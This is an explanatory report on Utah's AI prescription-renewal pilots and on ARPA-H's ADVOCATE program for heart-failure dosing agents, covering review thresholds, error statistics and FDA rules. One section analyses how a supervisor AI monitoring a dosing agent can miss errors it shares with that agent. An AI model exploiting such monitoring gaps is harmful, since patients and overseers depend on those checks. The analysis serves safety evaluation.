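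Doctronic, a company with a health chatbot and a telehealth service, signed the first agreement for prescriptions in October 2025 and began renewing them around the start of 2026. It charged $4 per renewal at launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed although it is still titled a draft, sets out the renewal procedure.

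1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of dispensed drugs. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
3. The software asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests.
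4. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

Legion Health, a virtual psychiatric clinic, reached a similar agreement in March 2026. Constantin reported on December 2 that the company still planned to launch by the end of the year (*Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*, 2026). Its patients must be stable, with no psychiatric hospital stay in the previous 12 months (Health Tech World, *Startup cleared to use AI for prescribing psychiatric meds*, 2026).

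Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarizes three more pilots that the state announced in October 2026. August AI may renew long-term medicines. Nolla Health may start treatment for mild to moderate acne, using photographs of the patient's face from five angles. Expect Fitness plans pelvic floor exercises and prescribes no drugs.

| Pilot | What the software may do | What it may not do | Status in late 2026 |
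|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | Start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled drugs such as opioids | Running |
| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric drugs, such as fluoxetine and sertraline | The same, and no benzodiazepines or antipsychotics | Launch planned by the end of the year |
| August AI | Renew long-term drugs for stable adults | Start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled drugs | Announced in October |
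| Nolla Health | Start and renew eight acne medicines that patients apply to the skin | Prescribe pills | Running since October 5 |

### Why renewing a dose is a dosing decision

Renewing a prescription for 90 days is a decision to keep the dose the same rather than raise or lower it. That decision can be wrong even if the dose was right when a doctor chose it, for example because the patient's kidney function has since declined and the drug is building up.

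State officials accept this point. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) states that whether a long-term drug is still right at its current dose depends on changes in kidney function, blood pressure, mood and other illnesses. Neither a pharmacy database nor one conversation with an AI reliably captures those changes. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) gives the example of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Unlike a pharmacist, Doctronic's software cannot measure the patient's blood pressure before renewing the prescription.

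A renewal can raise the dose a patient takes. Suppose a doctor tells a woman with low blood pressure to take half of each 20 mg lisinopril tablet and doesn't write a new prescription. Surescripts and the label on her bottle still show 20 mg a day. If she forgets to mention the change, the software may renew the prescription at twice the dose her doctor wants. One reason the office's memorandum gives for checking a patient's full medical record is that a doctor may have stopped or adjusted a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy data.

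Renewals can also keep a patient on too low a dose. Someone who started on a low dose and never had it raised may get the same dose every 90 days, and each renewal will count as a success if the patient reports no problems.

The software can't adjust a dose, so if a dose is doubtful, the safe response is to refer the patient to a clinician. Legion's software must do this if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's must do so when information conflicts, a case is too complex or the drug may be causing complications. Nolla's must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

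Most of these triggers depend on patients' own reports, which may not reveal developing mania. Legion's software can't start the akathisia loop, however, because it isn't allowed to raise doses or renew antipsychotics.

### How the review shrinks

The agreements follow the same pattern but set different thresholds.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve in advance | First 250 patients (later changed) | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
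| Doctors review every case afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Doctors review a sample | 5–10% each month | A random sample each month | At least 10% each month |
| Agreement required | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed "hard stops" |

A hard stop here is a condition that rules a patient out, such as pregnancy. The patient numbers for Nolla come from HealthDay (2026).

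Published accounts of Doctronic's review stages conflict. Becker's reported in January that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs, but the signed agreement requires this for the first 250 patients in total. The state has since changed the rule to require review of 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For the second stage, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision.

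The agreement lists the rate at which physicians agree with the software as a benchmark but sets no minimum. The office must still approve each move to the next stage and could insist on a high rate, but if it accepted a low one, outsiders could not cite a rule it had broken.

Counting by group is a clear improvement, but a group can be very broad. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, the cardiovascular group has about 40 drugs. Prescriptions for a few common ones, such as statins for cholesterol, could make up nearly all of the 250 cases. The whole group could then move to the next stage with hardly any evidence about the drugs that need the most care.

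### What 250 cases can show

To score over 98% on 250 requests, Legion's software may have at most four disagreements with the reviewing doctors, because five would make exactly 98%. If $p$ is the true rate of disagreement and the cases are independent, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{250}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{250-k}$$

In the second stage, over 99% agreement on 1,000 requests allows nine disagreements. The same calculation gives the chance of passing each stage.

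| True rate of disagreement | Passes the first 250 | Passes the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost never |

Software with a true disagreement rate of 3% would therefore pass the first stage about one time in eight, although the rate is meant to be under 2%. It would almost certainly fail the second stage, but by the time doctors had reviewed all 1,000 cases, about 30 patients would have received renewals or refusals that the doctors disagreed with. The test can also be too strict, since software with a true rate of 1% would fail the first stage about one time in nine.

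Serious errors are harder to rule out because they are rare. If the true rate were 1.2%, the chance of seeing none in 250 cases would be $0.988^{250}$, or about 5%. So finding none in 250 cases only shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1.2%. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 serious errors. To lower the limit to 0.1%, doctors would have to review about 3,000 cases and find no serious errors. Legion's first two stages total 1,250 cases, which would give a limit of about 0.24% if the doctors found none. These figures assume that the doctors notice every serious error in the cases they review.

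In the last stage, doctors would detect problems slowly. Suppose a service issues 2,000 renewals a month and two of them are seriously wrong. Doctors reviewing a 5% sample would see one of these errors about every ten months, during which the service would make 20. Sampling would work better if doctors reviewed more of the riskier renewals, such as those for blood thinners, and fewer of those for allergy tablets.

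### Results from Doctronic's first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, with every renewal still going to a doctor. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. If the same rates held for 1,000 requests, the results would look like this:

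| Software's decision | Reviewing doctor's opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Pass to a physician | Agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Thought it too cautious | 87 |

The doctors thus agreed with about 85% of all decisions and 91% of the recommended renewals. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information, and usually thought the renewal was fine. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises the figure from 91% to 97%. But the second review could only raise the figure, because it covered only renewals the first doctor had questioned.

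Under Legion's rules, the choice between these figures would greatly affect the software's chance of passing. At 91% agreement, it would average about 22 disagreements in its first 250 cases and would almost certainly fail. At 97%, it would have a 13% chance of passing. An agreement that sets a threshold should therefore also specify whose opinion counts and whether excessive caution counts as disagreement.

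Some of the doctors reviewing the 65 questioned renewals wanted laboratory results, the kind of information a doctor needs to tell whether an old dose is still safe. If doctors had reviewed these renewals only after they were issued, the patients could have collected their tablets before anyone asked for the tests.

Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was also small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, though the state has begun an independent review. The company's main earlier study found that the software's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but urgent care mostly concerns new problems rather than renewals of existing prescriptions.

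In a spring status update on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its software and doctors as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. The office also said that outside testers had found potential weaknesses under adversarial use, but it thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Since doctors were approving every renewal, the lack of incidents is weak evidence of how safe the software would be without their review.

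Doctronic was still in its first stage seven months after the launch. Its initial term ran until October 2026, and according to the state's published answers, any continuation would be a separate decision. The answers contain no mention of an extension or a move to the second stage.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the software to approve more of the cases it now passes to doctors. That would help some patients, but the earlier results would then come from a version no longer in use. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford quoted by TechTarget, warns that companies may substantially change an AI tool after its adoption without the same scrutiny again. The state could reduce this risk by restarting the count of reviewed cases after any major change.

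### When the doctor and the software are both wrong

In Doctronic's pilot, doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the software had gathered, so a fact missing from the conversation could mislead both the software and the doctor. Suppose a man's kidney function has halved since his last blood test, but he feels well and tells the software so. The software recommends a renewal, and the reviewing doctor reads the same answers and agrees. The case counts as a success, although the dose is now too high for him.

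An agreement rate also gives every case the same weight. If software correctly renews 249 prescriptions for allergy tablets and wrongly renews a blood thinner for one patient with a bleeding ulcer, its agreement rate is 99.6%.

Disagreement is not always a sign of danger either. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. If that rate is about 91% for recommended renewals, a second doctor in the software's place would almost certainly fail Legion's 98% test. Agreement may really be higher for Legion's patients, who are a narrower and more stable group. But a score above 98% could also mean that the cases were very easy, or that reviewers accepted the software's advice too readily, as happened in several of the sign-off experiments.

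Patient outcomes would provide better evidence. The state could order a blood test for a random sample of people after renewal and count how many doses should have changed. It could also compare hospital admissions among patients randomly assigned to an AI renewal or an ordinary one. Doctronic must report harm it learns about, but a patient who ends up in an emergency room may never tell the company. The state has postponed most measures of benefit until later stages, after the company has provided more evidence of safety.

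### The medical board's objections

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and check for side effects and new interactions. Without these checks, they wrote, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

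At a meeting in March, the board's chair, Alan Smith, had said he feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). He later told the news agency AP that when he sees patients after six months, their medical situation has often changed. He was particularly concerned about blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding.

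The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They concluded that the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care, and invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals.

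This was a reasonable answer to the demand for immediate suspension, because patients were getting a doctor's review, but a weaker one to the board's argument that each refill needs a clinician's reassessment. The pilot is meant to test whether doctors can stop approving renewals in advance, and safe results from the first stage can't show that.

National physician groups sided with the board. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, told the board in June that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. It opposes renewals without prior physician review until independent evidence shows they are safe, effective and fair to different groups of patients. It also wants evaluators to count the important problems the software misses. The American Medical Association has also warned that renewing a prescription is not a routine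 formality.

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favors AI, told AP that the opposition comes mainly from doctors and other health workers who fear for their income. Physicians do have a financial interest in keeping control of prescriptions, and Doctronic has one in selling renewals, but neither interest affects whether the software can detect that a patient needs a blood test.

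### Access to medicine

Utah argues for the pilots on the grounds that patients suffer when they run out of medicine. In the memorandum, officials cite estimates that failure to take medicines as prescribed is linked to about 125,000 US deaths a year, and that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. New patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The state also says that shortages leave up to 500,000 residents without adequate access to psychiatric care.

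The figure of 125,000 deaths overstates what renewals could achieve. Many people miss doses because they forget, dislike the side effects or don't think they need the drug. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, and even that share includes people who can't afford the medicine. Nobody yet knows how many Utah patients would have gone without their drugs if the pilot had not existed.

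Officials point out that a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of refill requests without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed. A strict rule for AI could therefore hold it to a higher standard than the services it would replace.

The memorandum acknowledges that the comparison with pharmacists is limited. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may remember them. An emergency refill also covers a short gap, whereas an AI service can issue repeated 90-day renewals. Patients without a regular doctor are often the ones who would benefit most from easier renewals, but they are also the least likely to have anyone else checking whether their dose is still right.

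The software could resolve part of this conflict by renewing a prescription for only 30 days and booking a blood test or appointment at the same time. The patient would not run out of medicine, and someone would soon check the dose. Doctronic's agreement already limits how many times a patient can renew a drug without seeing a clinician.

### Changes since the dispute

In May 2026 the office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record or arrange a video visit before renewing any prescription. It decided against this because many patients have no record the company could retrieve. Instead, it recommended that the company encourage patients to share their record or accept a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who decline why.

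Part of the justification was that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memorandum names metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, as one for which a kidney test is relevant. It also proposes laboratory checks for some other drugs that remained on the list:

- For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the software would ask about bleeding before every refill. The first supply would last 30 days, and a physician would check kidney function at about day 90.
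- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the company would need a recent blood test on file, and a physician would check the patient's salts and blood pressure at day 90.
- For prednisone, a steroid, the software could not renew short courses, and long-term users would see a physician at day 60 and every three months after that.

These proposals address the main weakness of a renewal by requiring new information about the patient before the same dose continues. The state has also removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and a headache medicine containing butalbital from Doctronic's list.

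The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped some claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The state now says participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

The medical board has gained a larger role and now has a working group that meets regularly with the office. State officials have also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. Nolla was the first company to meet the board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of the company's prescriptions, according to HealthDay.

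Nolla's acne creams and gels are a cautious place to start because their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla's rule against missed hard stops, meaning conditions that should stop the software, is also better than an agreement rate at catching the most important errors. But the rule is a strong test only if enough patients have such a condition. If 10 of the first 100 patients did and the software caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%.

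## Heart failure: AI agents built to raise doses, and the federal rules they must meet

Utah's software may renew a prescription but not change the dose. The federal government is now paying companies to build software that would also raise doses. In September 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical projects, chose six teams for a four-year, $62.7 million program called ADVOCATE. The program aims to produce an AI agent that manages heart failure between visits and adjusts patients' drugs without a cardiologist approving each change. The program has just begun, and its web page, ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE*, listed no results in early December.

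ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), which invited companies to apply, describes the agency's plan. A clinician would "prescribe" the agent to a patient, and the health system would decide which high-risk decisions still need a clinician's approval. A second AI would monitor the first and send doubtful decisions to a clinician. The agency wants this second AI to replace the practice of having clinicians approve every output in advance. It told applicants in its *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that it prefers more automation.

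### Why the agency chose heart failure

In heart failure, the heart can't pump enough blood to meet the body's needs. When the cause is weak pumping, doctors combine four classes of drug. Beta blockers slow the heart. ACE inhibitors such as lisinopril, and related drugs, relax the blood vessels. Spironolactone and similar drugs block a hormone that makes the body retain salt. SGLT2 inhibitors, which doctors first used for diabetes, make the kidneys remove more sugar and salt. SGLT2 inhibitors usually have a single dose, but doctors start the other three classes at low doses and raise them in steps.

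Few patients reach the doses that worked in trials. Atman Health (2026), one of the funded companies, says that only about 1% of eligible patients in major registries were on target doses of at least three classes. It adds that 1,454 of the 3,143 US counties have no practicing cardiologist. Tempus, another funded company, says that fewer than 25% of patients receive all the care that guidelines recommend. Both companies benefit from making the problem look large, and some patients are below target because their blood pressure or kidneys can't tolerate more. But with a gap this wide, many others are probably below target because nobody got around to raising their doses.

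As with insulin, quarterly appointments are too infrequent for so many dose increases, but raising doses faster helps only if someone checks each step. Rahul Deo, a co-founder of Atman, says one wrong adjustment can send a patient to the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or an abnormal heart rhythm. Blood pressure can also fall so low that the patient faints.

The choice of heart failure also had a regulatory reason. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the program, said in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* that the FDA cannot authorize an AI doctor but can authorize a technology that improves outcomes in heart failure. ARPA-H had first included people who had survived a heart attack, but an amendment narrowed the patient-facing agent to heart failure, according to EverGlade's *ARPA-H’s ADVOCATE Program*.

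That group still includes patients whose hearts pump normally but fill poorly, and the evidence for several of the four drug classes is weaker in these patients. An agent that raised everyone's doses to the same targets would expose some patients to the risks of a higher dose with little benefit.

### One increase and its checks

A hypothetical patient takes 10 mg of lisinopril a day, along with carvedilol (a beta blocker) and spironolactone. The software checks whether to raise the lisinopril to 20 mg. The thresholds here are examples, since a real protocol would depend on the patient.

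1. The software asks how many tablets she actually takes. If she skips every other one, she averages 5 mg a day, and taking the new prescription faithfully would quadruple her dose.
2. It confirms that none of her heart drugs has changed in the past two weeks. Otherwise it could not tell which drug had caused a problem.
3. It looks at several home blood pressure readings and asks about dizziness on standing. A typical reading of 118/70 with no dizziness would allow the increase.
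4. It finds a blood test from the past two weeks. Her potassium is 4.7 millimoles per liter and her kidney function is stable. Lisinopril and spironolactone both raise potassium, so an old result is not good enough.
5. It asks about new medicines and illnesses. Ibuprofen can harm the kidneys in combination with these drugs, the antibiotic from the San Francisco case raises potassium, and vomiting or diarrhea can dry her out.
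6. It books another blood test for one to two weeks later, then raises the dose. If her potassium comes back above 5.5, the software cuts the dose and calls a clinician.

If she misses the second blood test, her potassium can climb unnoticed while her weight, pulse and blood pressure all look normal. High potassium often causes no symptoms until it disturbs the heart's rhythm. Insulin pumps have a glucose sensor, but the home devices the agency lists for this program do not measure potassium. The software therefore needs a rule for a missing result, such as calling her the same day and returning to the earlier dose if she can't get tested soon.

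Symptoms are an even worse guide. Raising a beta blocker too fast can temporarily worsen heart failure, leaving the patient tired and breathless. Undertreated heart failure causes the same symptoms, so a rule that raised the dose whenever she felt worse could make her worse and then raise the dose again, as in the akathisia loop.

### The funded designs

Three companies are building the patient-facing agent. Atman says its language model reads records and talks to patients by phone and chat, while a separate program with fixed rules makes every clinical decision. The company says that the rules include more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 titration profiles, and that the program records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation. Such a program returns the same dose every time it is given the same facts, which makes it much easier to test than a language model.

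The system is weakest where the language model turns the patient's answers into inputs for the dosing rules. If the patient says that she takes "half of the white one" and the model records a whole tablet, the rules will correctly calculate the next dose from the wrong current dose. A company could reduce this risk by having the software read back what it recorded to the patient before any increase.

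According to ARPA-H, clinician-built rules in Updoc's system check every proposed action against approved protocols before it takes effect. This wording suggests that the conversational AI, or some other part of the system, proposes the action and the rules can veto it, whereas in Atman's design the rules choose the action. A veto can stop a bad increase, but it can't lower a dose when no reduction has been proposed.

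UpDoc's award is worth up to $9.2 million, and Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA are supporting the work, according to *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026). The company already has FDA clearance for software that adjusts insulin doses.

Tempus, which can receive up to $9.5 million, plans to extend its patient app, Olivia. The company says its agent will continuously track medical records and data from home heart-rate monitors, and run a deeper analysis when it detects a meaningful change. This could reveal a drop in a patient's pulse three days after a beta-blocker increase, long before a scheduled check. The agency's short description of the design does not mention a separate set of rules to control doses.

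Stanford University is building the supervisor, which Warraich expects to be the harder part of the program. The supervisor has three stages, each using more computing than the last. The first filters outliers, the second applies rules, and the third is an AI agent that researches a decision in depth and gives reasons for each conclusion, which people can inspect.

The examples in the table are inferences from the brief public descriptions of these designs.

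| Layer | An error it could catch | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Atman's rule program | An increase when potassium is already high | A false fact from the language model |
| Updoc's protocol check | A proposed dose outside the protocol | A reduction that nobody proposed |
| Tempus's monitoring | A slow pulse after a beta-blocker increase | High potassium without a new blood test |
| Stanford's outlier filter | A tenfold dose | An ordinary dose that is wrong for this patient |
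| Stanford's rules | A second increase after only three days | A situation that the rule writers did not foresee |
| Stanford's auditing agent | A clinic note that contradicts the drug list | A fact that is missing from every record |

If the auditing agent reviews only the cases that the first two stages flag, an ordinary-looking error may never reach it. As with sign-off, it should also review a random sample of unflagged decisions.

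The supervisor must also be able to put the patient-facing agent into a "safe mode". In heart failure, keeping every dose the same is usually safer than stopping the drugs, because suddenly stopping a beta blocker can be dangerous. But if a drug's current dose has raised the patient's potassium, keeping it the same is the wrong choice, so a safe mode for these drugs has to include a person who answers promptly.

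### When both AIs make the same mistake

Like any second checker, the supervisor adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. ARPA-H's solicitation requires the agent's rate of serious errors to be under 5% after the first year and under 3% after the second. It is unclear from the table of targets whether these are percentages of decisions, conversations or patients.

Suppose it means decisions, and that 1,000 patients each need eight. An agent at the 3% limit would make 240 serious errors in 8,000 decisions. If $e$ is the agent's error rate, $s$ is the share of its errors that come from a blind spot the supervisor has too, and $m$ is the share of other errors that the supervisor misses, the rate of errors that reach patients is

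$$r = e\,[\,s + (1 - s)\,m\,]$$

A supervisor that misses 5% of errors lets through 12 of the 240 if there are no shared blind spots. If a third of the errors come from shared blind spots, 88 get through, more than seven times as many. If the supervisor caught all the other errors, 80 would still get through.

The agency anticipated some of this. It requires the two AIs to be technically independent and wants their developers to train them separately, partly so that the supervisor does not just agree with the agent. But it excluded anyone who planned to build a foundation model (the large general model underneath such systems) from scratch, so the teams have to start from existing ones. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) note that many of these models share training text and tuning methods. They recommend that when one model has a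 weakness, hospitals check related models for it, and that an AI that judges another AI get its own validation.

Bad data can make both AIs fail at once, just as a wrong weight can make a dose limit fail, and the ADVOCATE teams will draw on records from the same health systems. If a patient's record shows another patient's potassium of 4.7, the agent will raise the dose and the supervisor will detect no rule violation, so a repeat blood test would protect the patient better than a third AI.

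### The planned tests

The first formal evaluation, due about nine months into the program, will use simulated patients. A year later, people will talk to the agents, and evaluators will compare the results with those of cardiologists. The agency can drop teams after each round. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory is the outside evaluator, so the companies will not evaluate their own work. In Utah, Doctronic's own physicians evaluated the company's work.

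The companies must file for FDA authorization within 24 months of their awards, or around September 2028. Atman says it will first run its system in shadow mode at a single center and apply at month 12 for permission to test it on patients.

Kaiser Permanente plans shadow-mode runs and randomized trials across 21 medical centers and more than 260 clinics, and Duke University will test the agents in five health systems and at rural sites. According to the solicitation, these trials will compare the agents with usual care on hospital stays, emergency visits, deaths from heart disease and serious adverse events. In Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI*, Manesh Patel, who leads the technical work at Duke, describes AI in medicine as having "great promise but little proof." The large trials come last and are scheduled to start after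 month 24, so the first FDA applications will probably rely on smaller studies.

Usual care may be too easy a comparison for these agents, as it was for the smart speaker that adjusted insulin. Nurses and pharmacists already adjust doses of heart-failure drugs by following written protocols. In a 2015 Cochrane review of randomized trials, more patients reached target doses of beta blockers, and fewer were hospitalized, when nurses managed the increases. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a team that included pharmacists followed an algorithm to adjust doses remotely under clinicians' supervision. More of its patients ended up on the recommended drugs, but patients were not randomly assigned, so those who joined may have been easier to treat.

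STRONG-HF, an international trial published in 2022, tested raising doses quickly after a hospital stay for heart failure. Doctors raised doses toward the full target within two weeks of the stay, with frequent visits, examinations and blood tests. Over the next six months, fewer of these patients died or returned to the hospital with heart failure than patients who received usual care. Because the trial combined fast increases with close checks, it does not support fast increases alone.

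None of this work tested an AI that changes doses by itself. A fair trial would assign some patients to the agent and others to a nurse or pharmacist with the same protocol and equally frequent contact. If both groups did equally well, the case for the agent would depend on its cost and on the need in counties with no nurse or pharmacist to hire. The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, told Fierce Healthcare that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight raises serious safety concerns.

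### When software needs the FDA's permission

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision software from regulation as a medical device if the software meets all four of the Act's conditions. The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding.

| Condition | Software that lists heart-failure treatments for a doctor | Agent that changes doses itself |
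|---|---|---|
| It does not analyze medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and sensors | Meets it | Fails if it analyzes, for example, a continuous heart tracing |
| It works with ordinary medical information, such as a laboratory result | Meets it | Depends on the data |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Meets it | Fails, because it acts on the patient's treatment directly |
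| It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation | Meets it if it explains its sources and data | Fails, because nobody reviews the change first |

The FDA says some software can be exempt, such as a program that lists heart-failure treatment options based on guidelines and the patient's disease stage. But it classifies software that calculates a patient's mealtime insulin dose as a device. It also considers any software that recommends treatment to patients or caregivers a device, though it chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

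The FDA recommends that developers satisfy the fourth condition by describing in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in studies. The output should also identify missing or unexpected patient data. The FDA does not accept software for urgent decisions under this condition, because a clinician would not have time to check the output. It also cites automation bias.

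The condition is that the software is meant to let clinicians review its advice independently, but the sign-off experiments showed that a clinician who could catch a bad recommendation may still miss it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) describes a public meeting in March at which officials said they had no specific recommendations on how developers should test whether clinicians can do this review. They also said that software built on a language model may qualify if it allows such a review.

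### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised the guidance on January 6 and reissued it on January 29. Critics had complained that the 2022 version added limits that Congress had not written into the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency made the changes without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for revisions of this size.

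The most important change is that the FDA will not enforce its device rules for software that gives a doctor one recommendation instead of a list, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA still considers this software a device. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate".

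The missing definition matters a lot for heart failure, because a patient on low doses of three drugs could reasonably have any of them raised next, or wait another two weeks. A program that recommends only doubling the lisinopril dose picks one of several acceptable options, so it should not qualify. But a developer could argue that its protocol makes that step the only appropriate one.

The FDA also clarified that occasional measurements, such as blood pressure at a clinic visit, do not usually count as a "pattern" under the first condition. In its examples, the cutoff falls somewhere between daily and hourly readings. The agency objected to software that analyzes hourly pulse and oxygen readings partly because those readings form a pattern. It did not raise that objection to software that predicts heart-failure admissions from daily readings, although it called that software a device for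 other reasons.

None of these changes exempts an agent that adjusts doses by itself, so the three ADVOCATE companies need FDA authorization. Atman plans to use the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of low- to moderate-risk device. Stanford's supervisor is meant to go through a separate process that qualifies tools for evaluating other devices.

### The FDA, Utah and Congress

By the same reading, Doctronic's software also looks like a device, because it deals directly with patients. The FDA has not intervened so far. In January it declined to comment on the Utah pilot and said the matter was outside its purview, according to a Politico report cited by Becker's Hospital Review. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told Politico that the agency might defer to the state, as it has with medical marijuana, or later decide the software needs authorization.

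By July the FDA had signaled that it did not plan to intervene (Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). The agency also said it had not authorized any AI chatbot, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian summary of the Associated Press report. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission (KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

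As a result, a Utah company can test software that renews lisinopril prescriptions without FDA authorization, while a company whose agent raises lisinopril doses faces two years of work before it can file for authorization. Raising a dose is riskier than renewing a prescription, so some difference in regulation makes sense. But the legal definition of a device does not depend on which of the two the software does, and the FDA could change its position on renewals at any time.

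California has passed a law that bars AI from independently performing clinical functions that require a license, according to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026). Kaiser, which is based in California, may therefore have to keep requiring a clinician's approval there, even for an agent that the FDA has authorized.

The House bill from January 2025, the Healthy Technology Act, would address a different obstacle, the federal requirement that prescriptions come from a practitioner licensed by law to prescribe. The bill would let AI count as such a practitioner if a state had authorized it by statute and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it. An ADVOCATE agent could eventually meet the FDA condition but would still need a state law. Doctronic's software would need both, since Utah has only agreed not to enforce certain rules against it. The bill lapses when the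 current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers have passed it by then.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes most AI in medical devices. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. They do not have to approve each decision in advance, so the Act does not automatically rule out autonomous dosing. The oversight must match the system's risk and autonomy. These requirements were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2, 2028 at the latest.
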